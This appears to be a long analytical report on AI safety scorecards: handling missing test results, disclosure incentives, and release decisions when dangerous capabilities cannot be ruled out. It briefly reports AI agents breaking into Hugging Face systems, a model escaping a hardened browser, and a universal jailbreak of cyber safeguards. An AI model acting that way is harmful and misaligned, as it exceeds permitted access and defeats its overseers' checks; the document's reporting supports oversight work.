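One overall number is more useful for estimating dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, before a developer adds safeguards. A model that is far ahead on coding and reasoning is probably also better at hacking. METR used general benchmark results in this way when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. For these capabilities, a high capability score should lower the estimated safety score, and a publisher can reasonably treat it as a warning that a test is urgent. I would be much more reluctant to use a low capability score as a substitute for the test.

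### Choosing a treatment

How to treat a missing result depends on what the rating is for and why the result is missing. In the table, "lowest possible score" means the bottom of the scale for that dimension, and the publisher should mark any such score as an assumption. A card with several missing results may need more than one treatment. A dimension with no valid test needs a separate judgement, because entering the lowest possible score would fail every system under the worst-component rule.

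| Reason for the gap | Yes-or-no decision | Ranking | Public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Drop the dimension and rescale | Compare systems on the dimensions that apply to all of them | Rescale, and name the dropped dimension |
| Not tested | Use the lowest possible score | Print bounds, and leave the order open where it depends on the gap | Print a bad rating that known results settle, and otherwise withhold |
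| No valid test exists | Keep it out of the formula and judge it separately | Drop it for every system, and say so | Name it next to the rating |
| Tested but not disclosed | Use the lowest possible score | Print bounds, and do not estimate the score from other systems | Same as "not tested", with a note that a result exists |
| Out of date | Use the lowest possible score until someone retests | Use the old score, marked as an estimate, if the system has changed little, and otherwise print bounds | Same as "not tested", with the old score and its date in a note |
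| Inconclusive | Use the lowest score that the result allows | Use the range that the result allows as the bounds | Print a rating only if the whole range leads to the same one |

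## How the treatment of gaps affects what developers test and disclose

A developer who knows how a publisher treats missing results can work out whether a test is worth running. System M averages 78 on five dimensions. Suppose its developer expects it to score 50 on the sixth, manipulation. If the publisher drops missing dimensions, M keeps its 78 and its Green rating until someone tests it for manipulation. A score of 50 would then lower the average to (390 + 50) / 6, or 73.3, which is Amber. If the publisher instead counts a missing result as zero, M starts at 65, and the same score would raise it to 73.3.

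| Treatment of the gap | M's average without the test | Change if the test gives 50 | Testing raises the average if the score is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the dimension | 78.0 | −4.7 | 78 |
| Fill in N's score of 75 | 77.5 | −4.2 | 75 |
| Fill in a pessimistic 30 | 70.0 | +3.3 | 30 |
| Enter zero | 65.0 | +8.3 | 0 |

The developer can run the test privately first and publish the result only if it beats the number in the last column.

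Leaving untested dimensions out of the overall score does more damage under the worst-component rule than under the average. Suppose a system scores 78 on all five tested dimensions. A 50 on the sixth would lower its overall score to 50 under the worst-component rule, but only to 73.3 under the average. A publisher who chooses the stricter rule for the sake of safety but leaves out untested dimensions gives developers a stronger reason to avoid tests that might reveal a weakness.

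### Why silence should give a developer away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained how firms could end up revealing the quality of their products without a law requiring it. The argument works by elimination. Suppose five developers have manipulation scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which.

1. If all five stay silent, readers expect 50 from each. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing.
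2. Readers now know that the silent developers have 50, 30 and 10, so they expect 30. The developer with 50 gains by publishing.
3. Readers expect 20 from the remaining two, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is left, and its silence reveals its score.

If readers assume from the beginning that any unpublished score is the worst one, 10, every developer with a higher score does better by publishing, so the process of disclosure takes one step.

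The argument assumes that each developer knows its score and wants readers to think well of it, and that readers know that the developer has one. It also assumes that publishing is free and that nobody can publish a false result. Finally, it assumes that readers notice when a developer publishes nothing and draw the right conclusion from it.

Most of these conditions don't hold in AI testing. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 15 points, for example, the developer that scored 30 also stays silent, because it would gain only 10 points. A developer that has never run the test has nothing to reveal, so readers can't tell whether a silent developer skipped the test or is hiding the result unless the scorecard labels the two cases differently.

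The assumption about readers also failed in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and those who expected a mild response withheld more.

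In the example with five developers, suppose readers expect 40 from a silent developer. Then the developers with 30 and 10 both do better by saying nothing. Buying an AI system is very different from playing a simple game in a laboratory, and a professional buyer can ask for the missing result. But buyers probably get less feedback than the game's players, because they may never learn what the withheld result was. The researchers conclude in a VoxEU column that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

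### How AI company ratings treat silence

For the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing, external testing and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The four companies that did not answer, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, finished in the bottom four places.

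The direct penalty for not answering the survey was probably small. Answering is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If reviewers weighted them equally, it would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87. xAI, which had answered in recent editions but not this one, fell from fourth place to seventh. However, reviewers also criticized it for weak risk assessment and for reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

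The survey could matter more as a source of evidence. The institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which publishes a whistleblowing policy, shared details through the survey or published related material. They got a C- and a D+ for governance, while three of the four companies that did neither got an F. Z.ai answered the survey and also got an F, so answering did not guarantee a better grade.

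Answering can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI said in its survey response that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The evidence sheets for xAI and Mistral note only that the institute found no information on this. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to internal use, and it admitted that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute advised only OpenAI to assess these risks earlier. Any other company that does the same thing has avoided this criticism by not disclosing it.

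Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no cases of retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported. All three companies still got an F. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, which is a serious limitation when the same grade covers both.

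Mistral argued to Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own, because its customers can build in the safety controls they need. That may justify different expectations about some safeguards, but it doesn't explain leaving a survey unanswered. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies initially had little or no interest in taking part, and that more than half now do. This is encouraging, but xAI's withdrawal shows that participation can also fall.

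The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a simpler rule because it rates disclosure itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, risk evaluations and usage policies. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, and no point if it discloses nothing. A company that publishes a bad risk evaluation can earn the same point as one that publishes a good evaluation, so being candid doesn't lower its score. The drawback is that the total score is a very limited measure of safety. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each, but their models aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

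Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own transparency reports. When six didn't, the researchers collected the evidence instead of giving those companies zero on everything. The three lowest scorers (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) were still among those six. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that scores depend heavily on effort.

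Asking companies for reports seems to lead them to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 in 2023, when the researchers used only public information, to 58 in 2024, when companies began to submit reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. The average score then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and a different group of companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power or energy it used for training.

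Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ended up in the middle of the index, although under the theory of disclosure the best companies should keep revealing more to separate themselves from the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

### The hospitals that didn't return a survey

The clearest test of penalising organisations for not reporting comes from American hospitals. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, grades hospitals from A to F on safety twice a year, using government data and its own voluntary survey. Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare stopped answering the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic and later sued over their grades. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled in their favour in March.

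The dispute concerned four of the 22 measures: electronic drug ordering, bar-code checks on medication, intensive care unit staffing, and hand hygiene. Before autumn 2024, if a hospital had no recent score for drug ordering, bar-code checks or hand hygiene, Leapfrog used the average score of similar hospitals. Leapfrog reasonably objected that hospitals could then benefit from other hospitals' good results without reporting their own.

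If a publisher fills gaps with the average of the published scores, every developer except the highest scorer may end up withholding its results. In the earlier example with five developers, the average is 50 at first, so the developers with 30 and 10 withhold their scores. The published average rises to 70, so the developer with 50 withholds too. That raises the average to 80, and the developer with 70 does the same. Only the developer with 90 still publishes, and the publisher gives the other four a 90.

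Leapfrog went to the other extreme. A hospital with no score from the previous two rounds now got 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100 on the four measures, or 60 out of 400. Hospitals that answered the survey averaged 362 in spring 2025, and none had the lowest score on all four measures. The Florida hospitals had scored 370 when they last took part, in 2021.

A second rule made the penalty larger. For hospitals that didn't answer the survey, Leapfrog dropped three other survey measures and spread their weight over the remaining measures of the same type. This raised the weight of the four low scores from 24% of the grade to 31%. Rescaling usually helps a system with a gap, but here it gave more weight to scores that Leapfrog had made up. At least four of the five hospitals got a lower grade that autumn than in the spring.

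Leapfrog's main defence was that hospitals avoid the survey to hide poor performance. It also argued that the scores were fair because they gave hospitals credit for having the relevant systems, and that higher participation improves safety. Its expert witness recalculated the grades without the four measures and found that the hospitals still did badly. The hospitals' expert filled all seven missing survey measures with average scores and reached a different conclusion. The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, found the evidence inconclusive on how much the four scores mattered, although he thought several facts supported the hospitals.

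Middlebrooks rejected Leapfrog's claim that hospitals that skip its survey are hiding bad results. Leapfrog had done no analysis to show that these hospitals are less safe, and its chief executive estimated that answering the survey takes two weeks of staff time. In disclosure theory, silence is weak evidence of a bad result when disclosure takes a lot of work.

He also found that Leapfrog had set out to punish hospitals for not taking part and presented the resulting grades to the public as measures of actual safety. Leapfrog explained the assigned scores in a footnote, but a witness for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach it. Only about 3% of visitors to the hospitals' pages opened the document describing the method. The hospitals' executives said that some patients delayed care or left against medical advice because of the grades.

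The penalty may well have encouraged participation, which rose from 73% to 79% after the change. But participation had already risen from 64% in 2023, so the penalty can't explain all of the increase. Middlebrooks found no evidence that the penalty had made patients safer.

The judge ruled that the practice was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. His order bars Leapfrog from using assigned values, different weights for hospitals that don't take part, or any other deduction for missing data when it grades the five hospitals. Leapfrog also had to withdraw three rounds of grades. The hospitals' side complained of grades based on "made-up data" in a statement quoted in WUSF's *U.S. judge rules Leapfrog's safety ratings were unfair to nonparticipating hospitals* (2026). WIOD's *South Florida Hospital Group Wins Case Against Leapfrog Group* (2026) reports that Leapfrog's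 president disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) reports that a federal judge denied the appeal in June and that the lawsuit led Leapfrog to change its grading.

The ruling applies to five hospitals under one state's law, and much of it depends on Leapfrog's motives and its website. It doesn't show that a buyer would be wrong to reject an untested AI system, because a buyer who does so makes no claim about how the system would have performed, whereas a publisher who gives it an F does. Clear labelling might have resolved the deception claim, but the order also forbids lowering a score for not responding, even if the publisher openly explains the deduction.

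### Objections to penalizing gaps

One objection to penalising gaps is that it favours rich developers. A large company can pay for every test on the list, while a small one may skip some because it can't afford them. Smaller developers can still do well on disclosure, since AI21 Labs and Writer scored higher on the transparency index than Google and Amazon, which are far larger. But describing a training process costs much less than testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, so the objection is stronger for safety tests.

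The best response is for someone other than the developer to pay for testing. If an independent group can test a released model without the developer's permission, the developer no longer decides whether the results have a gap. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that direct payments from developers compromise outside testers' independence, so the money should come from a common fund. Some evaluations will still need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can provide access before release or a version of the model without its safeguards.

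Penalties for gaps also make superficial tests more valuable to developers. Suppose M's developer finds an easy manipulation test on which M scores 90. If the publisher drops gaps from the average, that result raises M's average only from 78 to 80. If the publisher counts gaps as zeros, it raises the average from 65 to 80 and moves M from Amber to Green. If the developer instead ran a more difficult test and M scored 50, the average would be 73.3. The heavier the penalty, the more important it is for the publisher to control what counts as filling a gap. It should set a minimum standard for each test in advance, including the number of trials and the skill of the simulated attackers, and mark the test as "not tested" if a result falls short.

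The most serious objection to a penalty is that it presents a guess as a finding, which is the objection Leapfrog lost on. A publisher can avoid this by rating disclosure separately from safety. M would then have safety results for five dimensions and a disclosure score of five out of six, with no invented numbers. But readers may look only at the safety rating and pay too little attention to the gap, as the receivers in the experiment did. Withholding a good overall rating until the results are complete gives developers a stronger reason to test, also without inventing a score. This works best on developers who expect to do well. A developer who expects a bad rating may prefer to have none, so the scorecard still has to make the reason for the missing rating obvious.

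Developers also need time to respond. The Future of Life Institute sent out its survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Those six weeks are enough to answer 35 questions but may be too short to design and run a new safety test. When a publisher adds a dimension, it could announce the test one edition ahead and print "not tested, result due by" with a date, leaving the rating unaffected until then. The extra time should apply only to the developer's public rating. A hospital or bank that has to choose a system before that date gains no evidence from the deadline, so it should treat the dimension as untested.

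## Release decisions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer may want to release a model when its tests have not shown whether the model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon. A better test may take months, so the developer has to decide in the meantime whether to add safeguards.

### Three findings and two defaults

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before a developer treats it as seriously dangerous. "Threshold reached" means there is good evidence that the model can do it, and "threshold not reached" means there is good evidence that it can't. "Cannot be ruled out" means the evidence is compatible with either.

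Doubt is common because many tests give strong evidence in only one direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of hacking ability: solving professional-level security challenges, consistently exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network from start to finish. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity only if it does well on all three, so a poor result on any one rules out that rating. But a model that passes all three may still fail against a real target with active defenders.

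The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can settle the question.

| Finding | If someone must first prove danger | If the developer must first prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Cannot be ruled out | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Threshold not reached | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |

Under the precautionary rule, developers must treat a dangerous capability that has not been ruled out as present until they can show that it is absent. Until then, they must apply the safeguards that a confirmed finding would require.

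Taken literally, a rule that restricts any model whose dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out would restrict every model, because no set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers therefore need a standard short of proof for ruling a capability out. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High or Critical threshold. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger protections for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

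A finding that one model has not reached a capability threshold may not hold for the next model. In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross that threshold soon. Three months later OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections. The tests of Opus 4 included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out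 that Opus 4 could give the level of help that calls for ASL-3, but it did rule out the need for even stronger protections.

The decision led Anthropic to add classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also saw starting early as a chance to test and improve the protections before it needed them.

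In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They gave it an average success score of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It correctly answered four of ten biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But it did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and some of its errors could have set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. None of the biological tests listed in the card had novices try the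 work in a laboratory, which would have given the most direct evidence.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together put a model over it. This is a good argument, because a developer who compares each model only with the one before it might never see a change large enough to cause alarm.

The High label led to several safeguards, which according to Fortune (2025) included training the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI then treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in the same category in August 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

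### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and it solved none. The evidence conflicted, so "cannot rule out" was a fair description of it.

The same system card rules out High for AI self-improvement, because the model did about as well as its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on the other. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a success, so that a model doesn't look less capable just because it declined to answer.

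Because OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, it monitored conversations for dangerous hacking requests and required frequent users of high-risk functions to verify their identity. Automated monitors also send some high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for these safeguards, meaning one that works across many different requests. It worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when the testers had 200 attempts at each. OpenAI argued that other monitoring would still catch people who used such methods. A scorecard should therefore report both the label that triggered the safeguards and how well they worked.

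### Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

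Before it had a final answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused internal work on it that did not meet the stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the preliminary evidence about Astra as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, so the doubt about Astra did not cause every delay that summer.

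OpenAI's response was weaker than a strict precautionary rule would have required. Under its April 2025 framework, once a model is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only part of the work and did not say that its new controls met that standard.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. The model had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

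OpenAI decided to release Astra with stronger safeguards and to offer its most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first. The doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities had lasted 25 days. Doubt has lasted longer in biology, where OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High seven months after it released ChatGPT agent.

### Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds

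Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to that model.

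Two thresholds for biology are more informative than a single "High", because they separate a danger the developer acknowledges from one it still disputes. The wording also matters. In July Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which leaves open whether the model has them, whereas Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 does have them.

A finding of "not reached" can still involve a lot of doubt. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer applying the precautionary rule would have to explain why this was not a case of "cannot be ruled out".

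gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-written summary of a forum post, suggests one reason for such findings. To show that a model has crossed CB-2, a developer needs evidence about the whole process of making a weapon, which it cannot ethically test. To argue that the model hasn't crossed it, the developer needs only one step where the evidence is missing or weak. The article proposes adding warning levels based on things a developer can measure, such as how much time the model saves or how often people have to correct it. This would help, provided that the developer sets the levels before testing.

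### When precaution costs less than waiting

A simple calculation shows when doubt justifies safeguards. Suppose System M's missing manipulation test will take ten weeks, and its developer suspects that M could defraud people on a large scale. All the numbers are invented:

- If M has this ability and there are no safeguards, fraud costs the public $50 million a week.
- Safeguards prevent 80% of the fraud, but cost $1 million a week in staff time and blocked legitimate work.
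- Delaying the release costs $4 million a week in lost benefits.

If *p* is the probability that M has the ability, the expected losses over ten weeks, in millions of dollars, are

release without safeguards = 10 × 50 × *p* = 500*p*

release with safeguards = 10 × 1 + 10 × 50 × 0.2 × *p* = 10 + 100*p*

delay until the test is finished = 10 × 4 = 40

| Probability that M has the ability | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Delay |
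|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $11 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 40% | $200 million | $50 million | $40 million |

Safeguards are worth using if the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 2.5%, and delaying release is better if it is above 30%. The developer only needs to judge which range the probability falls in, not estimate it precisely. A longer test doesn't change the ranges, because all the losses grow with its length, but it does increase the loss from a wrong choice.

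The decision depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only 30% of the fraud, releasing M with them would cost $45 million at a probability of 10%, and delay would be cheaper. Release decisions should therefore take into account results such as the UK institute's jailbreak.

The thresholds fall sharply when the possible harm is larger. With losses of $5 billion a week, safeguards are worth their cost above a probability of 0.025%, and delaying release is better above 0.3%. Hardly any test could show that a probability is that low. A developer who relies on imperfect safeguards against the most severe harms therefore needs a better argument than "we have no definitive evidence".

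### Keeping suspicion and proof apart

Precautionary labels can make suspected and confirmed capabilities look the same. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, while the company's own announcement said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's wording left one reader confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

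The publisher can distinguish precautionary ratings from confirmed ones by printing the basis for each rating next to its level. GPT-5.3-Codex would be "High (precautionary, passed all three screening tests)" and Astra would be "Critical (confirmed, built working exploits)". Both ratings would trigger the full safeguards for their level, but readers would know that new evidence might overturn the precautionary one.

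### The cost of false alarms

Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on deliberately difficult examples, and only 24% of the answers it flagged belonged to the restricted categories. The share would differ in ordinary use, but OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms create more work for reviewers and can delay the detection of real attackers. Restrictions can also hinder defensive work like that of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new software bugs that it planned to disclose responsibly. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity.

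These drawbacks are a reason to set a date for resolving each precautionary label. The developer should state which test could settle the question and when it expects the result. If the test is inconclusive on that date, the safeguards should stay, and the developer should publish the reason and a new date. If the safeguards lapsed instead, a developer could escape them by running a weak test or none at all. In biology, where the decisive test may be unethical, the date can be a deadline for reviewing the indirect evidence.

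### Who decides when doubt counts

Developers currently decide for themselves whether to release a model when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it describes this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do it every time.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how much discretion developers have when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to cover only models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It had no robust test of that ability and said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. Uncertainty about the model's autonomy therefore did not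 trigger safeguards, although uncertainty about its hacking ability did. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model but acknowledged that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

Developers can also move the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic changed it to concern replacing world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic's system card is wrong to call the change a clarification. He has a good point. Anthropic attributed significant help for well-resourced attackers to Mythos 5 without safeguards, and that sounds much closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

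The expected-loss calculation shows why a developer might be too lenient. Suppose M's developer pays the full cost of the safeguards but would bear only 5% of the losses from fraud, through lawsuits and lost customers. Safeguards would then save the developer money only if the probability were above 50%, although they would benefit society as a whole at any probability above 2.5%.

Outside review is the best answer to this conflict of interest, but reviewers need access to the developer's evidence. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* points out that outsiders have essentially no way to disprove a developer's claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard. Reviewers should see the test results and any changes to the threshold, and be free to publish a different classification. They should examine findings of "not reached" especially closely, because a mistaken one leaves a dangerous model without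 the safeguards it needs.

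## Writing the scorecard and checking it

Outside reviewers may see a developer's private evidence, but most people have only the published scorecard. A good scorecard lets them see where each rating came from and recalculate the overall rating.

### The template

The card's headline should give the overall rating, the dimension that decided it, the aggregation rule, the coverage, and the name of every untested dimension. Below it, each dimension has a row with six entries.

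| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Rating | The score and colour, or the reason there is none |
| Version | The exact version tested, including its standing instructions and filters |
| Date | When testing finished |
| Tester | The organization that ran the test |
| Strength of evidence | A level from a published scale |
| Next step | Who will do what, and by when |

The publisher has to define the levels of evidence. On M's card, evidence is strong if an outside organization ran the test and the test report gives a margin of error, moderate if only one of these is true, and weak if neither is. A real scale would also depend on the size of the test and the skill of the simulated attackers.

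This column matters because similar results can rest on very different records. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four sets of records from AI agents that looked alike. Each set was scored on twelve kinds of information needed to reconstruct an agent's decisions, and the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 out of 1. A reader who saw only the outcomes would not have known that some of the records were much thinner. This is a small demonstration by one researcher, so the figures may not hold for agent evaluations in general.

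### System M's finished card

The scores are the ones M has had throughout, and the other details are invented.

| Headline | System M, version 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | Red (human oversight, 40) |
| Rule | Worst component |
| Coverage | Five of six dimensions |
| Not tested | Manipulation |
| Average of tested dimensions | 78 (possible range with all six: 65 to 81.7) |

| Dimension | Rating | Version | Date | Tester | Evidence | Next step |
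|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 85 (Green) | 2.1 | June 2026 | Outside lab | Strong | Lab retests by December 2026 |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 90 (Green) | 2.1 | June 2026 | Developer | Moderate | Outside lab repeats the test by January 2027 |
| Harmful-content refusal | 95 (Green) | 2.1 | May 2026 | Developer | Weak | Developer publishes a margin of error by November 2026 |
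| Privacy | 80 (Green) | 2.1 | May 2026 | Developer | Moderate | Developer retests by May 2027 |
| Acceptance of human oversight | 40 (Red) | 2.1 | July 2026 | Outside lab | Strong | Developer retrains M, and the new version gets a new card |
| Manipulation | Not tested | – | – | – | – | Outside lab runs the test that N took by December 2026 |

The average is deliberately left without a colour. On its own it would be Green, and a headline with both a Red and a Green would let a salesperson quote whichever was more convenient. The range next to the average shows what it would be if manipulation got its lowest or highest possible score.

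M's overall rating would be Red whatever a manipulation test found, so the publisher can print it now. If the developer had raised the oversight score to 80, every coloured cell on the card would be Green, but a bad manipulation result could still lower the rating. The headline should then read "No overall rating (manipulation not tested)".

### A separate colour for "not tested"

Readers will interpret Red, Amber or Green as a level of danger, even in a cell that nobody tested. Amber would look like a measured moderate risk, and pale green like a pass with reservations. Red is the cautious choice, but it would make M appear to have two failures instead of one failure and one untested cell.

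Grey works better, as long as the cell also contains the words "not tested". People often use grey for things that don't apply, and a colour-blind reader or someone with a black-and-white printout may not be able to tell it from the other colours. A "not applicable" cell should look different, for example white with a dash and a short reason.

An inconclusive result is the only case where the risk colours can still help. If the evidence rules out Green but fits both Amber and Red, the publisher can print "inconclusive: Amber or Red" in a grey cell. This tells readers what the test established without using a colour that suggests the question is settled.

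### Why coverage should stay out of the safety score

Coverage measures how much evidence there is, and the component ratings measure how safe the system looked in the tests. If the publisher averages them, a developer can offset dangerous behaviour by running more tests. Suppose a system scores 45 on all six dimensions, so its overall rating is Red. If the publisher adds the system's 100% coverage as a seventh score, the average rises to 370/7, or about 53, and the rating becomes Amber.

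Adding coverage to the average raises M's score from 78 to 78.9, because its coverage is 83%. M would get a small bonus even though its scorecard is incomplete.

Ulurmak and Kurban also argue for reporting capability, behaviour under attack, and governance disclosure separately. In their comparison of ten models, Meta's Llama 4 scored highest for resisting 100 attack attempts, at 0.52 out of 1, while none of the four closed models scored above 0.40. The governance scores followed a different pattern, so the models' order in a single total would depend partly on the weight given to disclosure. Because the underlying tests used different methods, Ulurmak and Kurban are right to present the comparison as an illustration rather than a ranking.

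Their table also puts a dagger next to each of the 13 basic scores, out of 70, that they estimated, and next to every total that uses an estimated score. A publisher who fills a gap with an estimate should do the same.

### The report behind each row

A scorecard is too small to explain how each test worked, so every row needs a link to a fuller report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what that report should contain for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

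Their checklist starts with the threat the test represents and an example question. It then covers how graders scored the answers, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is. The report should also compare the model with people who took the same test, or explain why it doesn't.

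The remaining items concern the developer's judgement. The developer should state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether it set these criteria in advance. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. Readers can learn a lot from knowing, for example, that the staff had two days or that one of the experts disagreed.

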